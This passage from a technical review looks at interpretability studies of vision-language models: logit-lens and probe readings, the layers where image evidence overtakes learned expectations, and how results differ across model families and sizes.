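The old rule treated a model's response as invented if its average log-probability per token was higher than that of a fixed refusal sentence. But the models always generated their most likely next token, so their responses almost always scored higher than a sentence written by someone else. Suppose a model responds, "The image you provided is completely black", with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, and the fixed sentence "The image is completely black" scores −2.0. The old rule would have treated the response as invented, although the two sentences mean the same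 thing.

The response scored higher in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this step, and 4,299 of those cases were refusals. The problem was visible in the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, which invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black images, yet the old rule classified 98.9% of its cases as sycophancy. The corrected version uses another language model to judge the response itself.

Hong and Quan also narrowed their claim about what happens inside the models. Linear probes separated black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models, and from the first layer in eight of them. When the researchers assigned the labels at random in three of the models, the probes performed at chance, so the result isn't an artefact of the method. But despite nearly identical probe results, the share of black images for which a model invented an answer instead of refusing ranged from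 1.1% to 99.4%.

The corrected paper therefore claims only that the hidden states register the absence of an image, not that they encode the answer or that the model uses the signal. A black image is also far easier to detect than a caption with one wrong colour, and the only answer it supports is that the question cannot be answered.

The word "belief" also overstates the evidence from the output probabilities. To pass the first check, a statement about the black image had to become about 4.5 times as probable per token as it was with the real image. A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.45% meets that standard but is still very unlikely. The shift shows that the model is sensitive to the missing image, but not that it concluded the image was missing and then held that conclusion back.

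### Reading a specific answer

To show that a model formed an answer, researchers need to decode that answer and find it ranked above the alternatives. For example, if a caption gives the wrong color for a yellow banana, they need to find "yellow" ranked above other colors, because a signal that the caption looks wrong doesn't show that the model had identified the right color.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this question. Its prompts ask about the colour, material or shape of an object and contain no false claim. The researchers apply the logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object and score the correct word by the share of competing words of the same kind that it outranks. If "yellow" ranks 40th in the vocabulary at one token, "brown" 15th, "red" 900th and "blue" 2,000th, "yellow" outranks two of its three competitors and scores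 0.67. A simple classifier then combines the scores from all the layers. An error counts as one where the model had encoded the evidence only if the classifier recognises both the object and its attribute.

By this measure, LLaVA-1.6-7B had the evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70.0%. The researchers also calculated a lower limit, in case the classifier finds evidence that isn't there. They added noise to the object and counted how often the classifier then missed the evidence. They assume that it would miss evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly absent. With u for the share of errors where the evidence is encoded, this gives:

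u ≥ 1 − (share missed in the original images) / (share missed in the noisy images)

For LLaVA, the classifier missed 15.6% in the original images. The reported lower limit of 77.5% implies that it missed about 69% in the noisy ones, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.69 is about 0.775. The limit depends on the assumption, which nobody can test directly because there is no independent record of when evidence is absent.

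The classifier's readings are more specific than a mismatch signal because they identify the colour. They still fall short of a formed answer, because readings at image tokens that come before the question show that the colour was available to the model, but not that the model had started to answer with it. Increasing attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier found evidence and 12% of the others.

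Ranking first at the answer position does not show that a correct answer has formed either, because the leads Zhang found in the middle layers seemed to reflect a bias towards "yes". Zhang also tried to change answers by copying hidden states. The only clear success was at a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3-8B, which flipped 13 of 50 answers. Neither "yes" nor "no" was among the top five tokens decoded from that head's output. The layers where an answer could be decoded had almost no measurable effect on the model's answer.

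The lead therefore has to depend on the picture. The table compares what researchers should see at the answer position if a false claim displaced a formed answer with what they should see if the model only detected that something was wrong.

| Reading | Formed answer, later displaced | Mismatch signal only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for true against false text | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Image-consistent answer against the claimed answer, middle layers | Clear lead | No clear lead |
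| Image-consistent answer against answers that neither source supports | Clear lead | No clear lead |
| Same text with a different picture | The lead moves to the new picture's answer | No answer takes a lead |

The X-ray study could be adapted to test this. Researchers could collect equal numbers of X-rays with a finding on the left and on the right of the chest, ask the model which side the finding is on without giving it a report, and keep only the images it answers correctly. They would then add a report naming the wrong side and decode "left" and "right" at every layer. If the correct side scored higher in the middle layers and the report's side scored higher at the output, the model would have formed the correct answer and then overridden it. If a probe could detect that the report was wrong but the correct side never scored higher, the signal would be only a detected mismatch.

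## How the pattern differs across model families and sizes

For false captions, Li and colleagues published log-ratio curves from only one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, so comparisons across model families have to rely on studies of other kinds of conflict. In the broadest lens study, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked ten models plain questions, such as "What color is the banana?", about altered pictures. The image therefore conflicted only with what each model had learned in training.

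### Ten models and a blue banana

The pictures come from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset with 493 items on colour and 727 on size. The colour items show objects in unusual colours, and the size items show two objects with their usual relative sizes reversed. Seven of the models are small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other three are larger versions of some of them.

At each layer, the lens score for an answer was the highest logit among its six written forms: lowercase, capitalised, uppercase, two forms with a space in front, and pieces of the hex code used for the colour in web design. For BLIP-2, the image's colour ranked about 170th in the model's vocabulary with a single form and about third with all six.

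A crossover counts only if the image's answer still leads at the next layer. The paper also mentions "transition constraints" without defining them. The table gives the average relative depth of the crossover and the share of items on which the image's answer led the expected one at the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Colour: crossover | Colour: image wins | Size: crossover | Size: image wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
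| DeepSeek-Janus | 30 | 36% | 91% | 49% | 70% |
| LLaVA-Next | 32 | 40% | 82% | 47% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 42% | 91% | 53% | 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 60% | 96% | 61% | 92% |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 62% | 92% | 70% | 58% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 66% | 58% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 71% | 75% | 64% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 52% | 91% | 45% | 81% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 37% | 87% | 54% | 74% |
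| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 57% | 96% | – | – |

The depth of the crossover is a poor predictor of how often the final answer follows the image. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B crossed over at similar depths for colour, but the final answer followed the image 96% of the time in one and 58% in the other. The ranking of models also depends on the question. BLIP-2 did well on colour but worst of all on size.

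The win shares probably exaggerate the differences between families. As a baseline for a steering experiment, the researchers measured how often three of the small models followed the image on 293 of the colour items. The rates were 83.6% for InternVL2, 86.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 88.4% for Qwen2-VL. The same models' win shares under the lens were 58%, 91% and 75%, so the spread shrinks from 33 points to about 5 and the order changes. The researchers don't explain why the two measures differ. One likely reason is that the lens compares two colour words at the first answer token, where InternVL2 usually started its answer with something else.

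The language model inside each system may matter more than the system's family. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, which use Llama-2 and Mistral, crossed over at about 40% of their depth for colour. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses Qwen2, crossed over at 60%, closer to Qwen2-VL's 71%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in their image encoders and training.

### Why the image's answer comes second

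These curves run in the opposite order from a late override. For the blue banana, "yellow" leads first and "blue" overtakes it.

Much of the difference comes from the answer that competes with the image-correct one. If the picture shows a blue banana, a model can guess "yellow" from the word "banana" alone, but "blue" can't compete until the colour information from the picture reaches the answer position.

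Noise is unlikely to explain the order. If an independent coin toss decided which answer led at each layer, the first lead to hold for two layers in a row would start at layer 5 on average. The earliest average crossover, in DeepSeek-Janus, was at layer 10.8. This comparison is rough because neighbouring layers resemble each other, which would make the average start later than layer 5.

The captioned banana in Li and colleagues' paper fits the same sequence, with "yellow" leading early and another colour overtaking it. Both results are what we would expect if the answer position first encoded the answer suggested by the question and received information from the rest of the prompt later. The early lead of "yellow" looked like an image-consistent answer in the captioned case, because the question's suggestion happened to match the picture, but it counted as the model's prior in the blue banana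 case.

The swapped-image control would test this. If the captioned banana were green and "yellow" still led in the early layers, the lead would have come from the question.

The crossover rule also limits what the study can find, because it identifies only where the image's answer takes the lead. Suppose "blue", the image's answer, leads at layers 15 and 16 and "yellow" leads from layer 17 to the output. The rule assigns this item a crossover at layer 15, and the win share counts it as a failure. You can't tell from either number that the image's answer led and then lost.

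Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' comparison of successes and failures includes 808 colour failures across the ten models. The appendices plot average logits and the spread of crossover layers, but they don't report in how many of the 808 failures the image's answer led at an earlier layer. Counting these would take little work, since the researchers had already decoded every layer for these items. The paper describes the learned expectation as overriding what the model perceived, but by this it means that the model encoded the image information and the expectation still determined the answer. That is a weaker claim than saying the image's answer was ahead at some layer and then lost its lead.

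Their steering experiment suggests that the crossover layer is where an answer becomes visible, not where the model determines it. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures. In InternVL2, adding it at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13 and almost nothing at layers 19 and 26. The 3.4-point gain amounts to ten of 293 answers and is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several layers and strengths, apparently on the same items.

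### Image evidence in failed answers

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mainly conclude that models' perception is sound but that they fail at "arbitration" between image and expectation. Besides training probes, they ran each model on the altered and the ordinary picture of the same object and measured the straight-line (L2) distance between the two hidden states 75% of the way to the crossover layer. If failures came from poor perception, the altered picture should have moved the hidden state less in the cases where the model failed.

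Across the ten models, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures, and the difference was not significant in six of them. In three of the other four, failures had the larger average distance. In the fourth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average distance was 20% larger for successes.

A distance shows that the picture changed the hidden state, but not how. Suppose one entry of a hidden state holds evidence for "blue", another holds brightness, and the ordinary picture gives (1, 1). Altered pictures that move the state to (4, 1) and (1, 4) both produce a distance of 3, but only the first adds evidence for "blue". Distances are also hard to compare between models. At the same stage, DeepSeek-Janus averaged 178.6 and LLaVA-Next 3.8, yet LLaVA-Next followed the image on most items.

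Several failure groups are also small. LLaVA-OneVision had 22 failures and BLIP-2 had 32, so only a large difference would reach significance. The absence of a significant difference is weaker evidence for these two models than for InternVL2, which had 212 failures.

Across the small models, the success rate correlated strongly with the final-layer gap between the two answers' logits (ρ = 0.847) but only weakly with the distance (ρ = 0.198). A model succeeds in this analysis when its final-layer logit is higher for the image's answer, so the gap and the success rate measure nearly the same thing. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.198 doesn't rule out a moderate relationship between distance and success.

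The choice of layer to measure may matter most. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, measured a similar distance, between the last token's hidden states with and without the picture. They split the questions by whether removing the picture changed the model's answer. The two groups had similar distances in early layers but diverged from a certain layer on, which the researchers call the visual integration point.

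Long and colleagues then compared each question's average distance with whether the model answered correctly, on a benchmark of pictures that contradict expectations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rank correlation was 0.15 for layers before the integration point and 0.72 from that point on. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured before the crossover, where Long and colleagues would also have found little connection with the outcome. The model may therefore start with the same image information whether it fails or succeeds, but use less of it in later layers when it fails, which is compatible with the arbitration account. The division is less clear in Gemma-3-4B, where the correlation was already 0.47 in the early layers.

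Long and colleagues also measured the distance between logit-lens readings instead of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation with correct answers was between −0.23 and 0.29 for logit-lens readings, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for hidden states. Much of the difference between a model that uses the image and one that ignores it apparently doesn't appear in logit-lens readings.

### Where each model turns the image into an answer

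Long and colleagues found a visual integration point in all ten models they examined. It was at layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B, and it stayed roughly the same across datasets. Their grouping partly guarantees that a gap exists, because a question whose answer changes without the picture must end with different hidden states. The layer where the gap opens is more informative, although they chose it by eye for most of the analysis.

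Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, divided the layers into stages by training a probe at each layer to name the breed of a dog in a picture, always with the question "Does this image show an animal?" They then changed the prompt and recorded at which layers the probes got worse. Replacing a word with a synonym affects layers that combine the picture with the wording, while replacing "animal" with "plane" also changes the answer. Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" changes only the form of the answer.

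In LLaVA-1.5, the first four layers barely reacted to changes in wording. Layers 5 to 11 were sensitive to the exact words, and layers 12 to 15 seemed to hold the decision in a form that didn't depend on whether the answer was to be given as "yes" or "1". From layer 16 on, the hidden states increasingly reflected the required format. LLaVA-Next with a Llama-3 language model had the same stages at similar depths. Qwen2-VL had them in the same order, but with fewer layers before the wording mattered and more for reasoning. Yu and Lee attribute the shift to the underlying language model, and the crossover depths of the LLaVA models are consistent with this. None of Yu and Lee's prompts contained a conflict.

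LLaVA-1.5-7B has now been through enough studies to show how much the method matters:

| What researchers measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Decision readable regardless of answer format (Yu and Lee) | 12–15 |
| Image's colour overtakes the expected colour (Nooralahzadeh and colleagues) | 13.5 on average |
| Turning points in the source of predictive information (Wu and colleagues) | 18–20 |
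| Correct token pulls ahead of every other token (*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*) | From about 21, peaking at 24 |

The "decisive" layer in this one model is 38% to 75% of the way through, depending on the measurement. That range is as wide as the range of crossover depths across all ten models in the arbitration study, so depths can be compared between families only if they were measured with the same method.

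The Wu entry comes from Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, who asked how much the image tokens and question tokens each reveal about the answer. They split the total information I into four parts:

I = R + U(V) + U(L) + S

R is information that the image tokens and question tokens both contain, U(V) is information that only the image tokens contain, U(L) is information that only the question tokens contain, and S is information available only from the two together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, U(V) peaked early and then declined. By the last layer, U(L) made up about 82% of the total and U(V) about 6%.

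U(L) describes where the information is, not where it came from, so this is not evidence that late layers prefer text over images. Once attention has copied "yellow" from the image tokens to the question tokens, the colour counts as language information. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens, U(V) rose, as expected if the information normally moves along that route. The prompts were ordinary questions about pictures and contained no false claims.

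The same movement may explain an apparent difference between families in activation patching. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing only the image tokens' hidden states had almost the full effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but 81% of it in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL. They patched each model shortly before its crossover, at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, so InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL had more layers before the patch in which to copy the colour to other tokens. In the larger versions of all three, patching the image tokens alone had the full effect.

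Families also differ in whether a correct answer, once ahead, stays ahead. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, the correct token's lead in PaliGemma peaked at layer 14 of 18 and then narrowed, while in Qwen2-VL it rose and fell more than once. One PaliGemma example resembles a late override. The model was shown a picture of a dog with a collar and asked whether the dog was wearing one. "Yes" gained ground up to layer 10, but by layer 14 "No" was strongly ahead, and it became the answer. The prompt contained no false claim, and the early rise may not have come from the collar, because many models lean towards "yes" by default.

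In the same study, researchers deleted parts of the hidden state to see which models depended on them. In LLaVA-1.5, deleting five selected entries at layer 31 cut accuracy on object-identification questions from 100% to 91.7%. Deleting about half of all entries at a late layer lowered accuracy by at most one point in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. If LLaVA's answers depend unusually heavily on a few late components, a late reversal in LLaVA might not be typical of other families. The evidence is thin, however, because LLaVA's overall accuracy fell by only 2 points on 200 questions.

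### Which source each family favours

Behavioural studies of conflicting text also find differences between families, but they don't agree about which family favours what.

Hua and colleagues paired images with wrong captions and asked models about either the image or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the image even when asked about the caption. When asked about the image, LLaVA-1.5 often followed the caption on two datasets, one of general photographs and one of bird colours, and Qwen2.5-VL did so on the two CIFAR datasets.

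In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models an image and a conflicting passage. Each model was about equally accurate with either source alone, scoring between 82% and 88%.

| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 33% | 55% |
| InternVL3 | 30% | 57% |

LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image in one study and the text in the other. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the image in the experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues but towards the text in the other study. A family's preference seems to depend at least as much on the material as on the model.

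The strength of each source is one such factor. When Pan and colleagues blurred the images, Qwen3-VL's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85% to 65%, and the share of answers that followed the image when a conflicting passage was present fell from 47% to 3%. The evidence-weighing account of Barua and colleagues would predict this shift toward the text. The small size of CIFAR images may similarly explain why Qwen2.5-VL followed captions on them but not on larger photographs.

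Hua and colleagues link these preferences to the models' hidden states. Across all models, datasets and question types, accuracy was higher when the clusters of hidden states matched the requested source better than the other one (a correlation of 0.94). But these states came from the last layer, where the answer is almost determined. States that lead to "dog" should cluster together whether the word came from the image or the caption, so the correlation doesn't show at which layer the model began to favor one source.

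Pan and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that cause the preference. They copied each head's output from a run with only the image, and from a run with only the text, into the run with both. A small group of heads moved the answer in the expected direction each time, and ten examples were enough to find them. The method measures influence on the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the image-consistent answer led before those heads acted.

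### When sound contradicts video

Models that combine video and sound are a more distant family in which to test the pattern. In this test the video conflicts with the soundtrack, for example when a barking dog appears on screen while a revving engine is heard, and the prompt again makes no false claim.

Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, applied the logit lens to VideoLLaMA2-7B on 1,281 such conflicts, using yes/no questions. The "snap layer", after which the top prediction no longer changes, averaged 25.5, plus or minus one, in a model whose last layer is number 27. Three rounds of additional training, meant to align sound and video better, changed how often the model answered "yes" but did not move the snap layer.

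Switching off attention heads one at a time identified 21 in layers 15 to 18 that seemed to help the model handle conflicts. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs*, a related paper that uses the same measurements, concludes that the model detects the conflict early and overwrites it later.

The lens readings don't show an overwritten answer. No target answer had much probability before layer 18, so the heads acted before any answer was readable. An abrupt commitment to an answer at layer 25 could mean that it replaced a correct one there, or equally that the model had no stable answer until then. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the heads and the late commitment is only correlational.

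The list of heads is uncertain. The test used 100 examples and counted a head if switching it off raised the failure rate by one percentage point, which is one answer. It also covered only layers 14 to 27, so it could not have found heads in earlier layers.

The answers were also unbalanced, since "No" was correct for 92% of the conflict examples. Another model, InternVideo2, scored 60.1% on the full benchmark and 27.8% on the conflict examples, and the researchers conclude that the conflicts misled it. But a model that ignored both recordings and answered "yes" three quarters of the time would score about 29% on these examples. The researchers recognise that the imbalance can make results misleading, and they use the full, balanced benchmark to compare the training methods.

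*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that audio-visual models tend to favour vision over sound, and that their understanding of sound drops by up to 56% when the two conflict.

### What changes with size

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models commit to the image's answer earlier and by wider margins. Their colour results support this for InternVL2, where the crossover came at 66% of depth in the smaller model and 37% in the larger, and for Qwen2-VL, where it came at 71% and 57%. In LLaVA-1.5 the crossover came later in the larger model, at 52% of depth compared with 42%, and the image's answer won 91% of the time at both sizes. On questions about object size, InternVL2's crossover hardly changed between the two models, and the image's answer won slightly less often in the larger one, 74% of the time compared with 76%.

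Long and colleagues found that the visual integration point moved less with model size, staying at about 60% of the depth in Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. But the hidden states of the larger models depended more on the picture after that point, once the researchers adjusted for the size of the states.

In the largest behavioural comparison, *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes. It first asked each model the question without the picture to find the answer that model expected, then counted how often the model kept the same wrong answer after seeing the picture. The models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, so datasets that assume the same expected answer for every model will sometimes be wrong about a particular one.

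| Family | Smallest model | Kept the expected answer | Largest model | Kept the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B | 72% | 72B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 63% | 72B | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 59% | 8B | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 56% | 27B | 39% |
| InternVL3 | 2B | 63% | 78B | 37% |
| InternVL3.5 | 2B | 52% | 38B | 30% |

According to the paper's abstract, reliance on expectations doesn't improve with scale, but the overall rates fall with size in every family. The claim fits some categories of question better, and InternVL3 did stop improving between 38 and 78 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues also found that the image greatly changed larger models' confidence on more items, but the share of items where it had little effect did not shrink accordingly.

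LLaVA-OneVision's ranking also depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter version followed the image on colour more often than any other small model in the arbitration study, but here it kept its expected answer 67% of the time, the worst result among models of similar size.

Neither study establishes how model size affects late override. A larger model could make fewer errors, with the remaining ones developing across layers in the same way, or that development could change too, as Pandey's text-only results suggested. The decoding gains that Li and colleagues reported for five models don't show which of these happens.

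### Models that the readings leave out

The lens evidence comes from open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest vision-language model among them is Qwen2-VL-72B. Its crossover readings come from tests with recoloured objects, and it has no published log-ratio curve for false captions. Ma and colleagues examined only the answers of newer open models, including Qwen3.5, but researchers could apply the same lens to these models because their weights are available.

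Outside researchers cannot decode closed models layer by layer, because a lens needs the hidden states and they can see only the models' answers. Long and colleagues note that their method excludes commercial systems for this reason, and *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* gives GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision as examples of models that nobody can test without access to their internals. The companies that built such models could run the readings themselves.

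Frontier models still have this problem. When Ma and colleagues tested models on images that conflicted with the answers the models expected, GPT-5.5 kept its expected answer in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. Any of the four explanations for a wrong answer could produce these rates.
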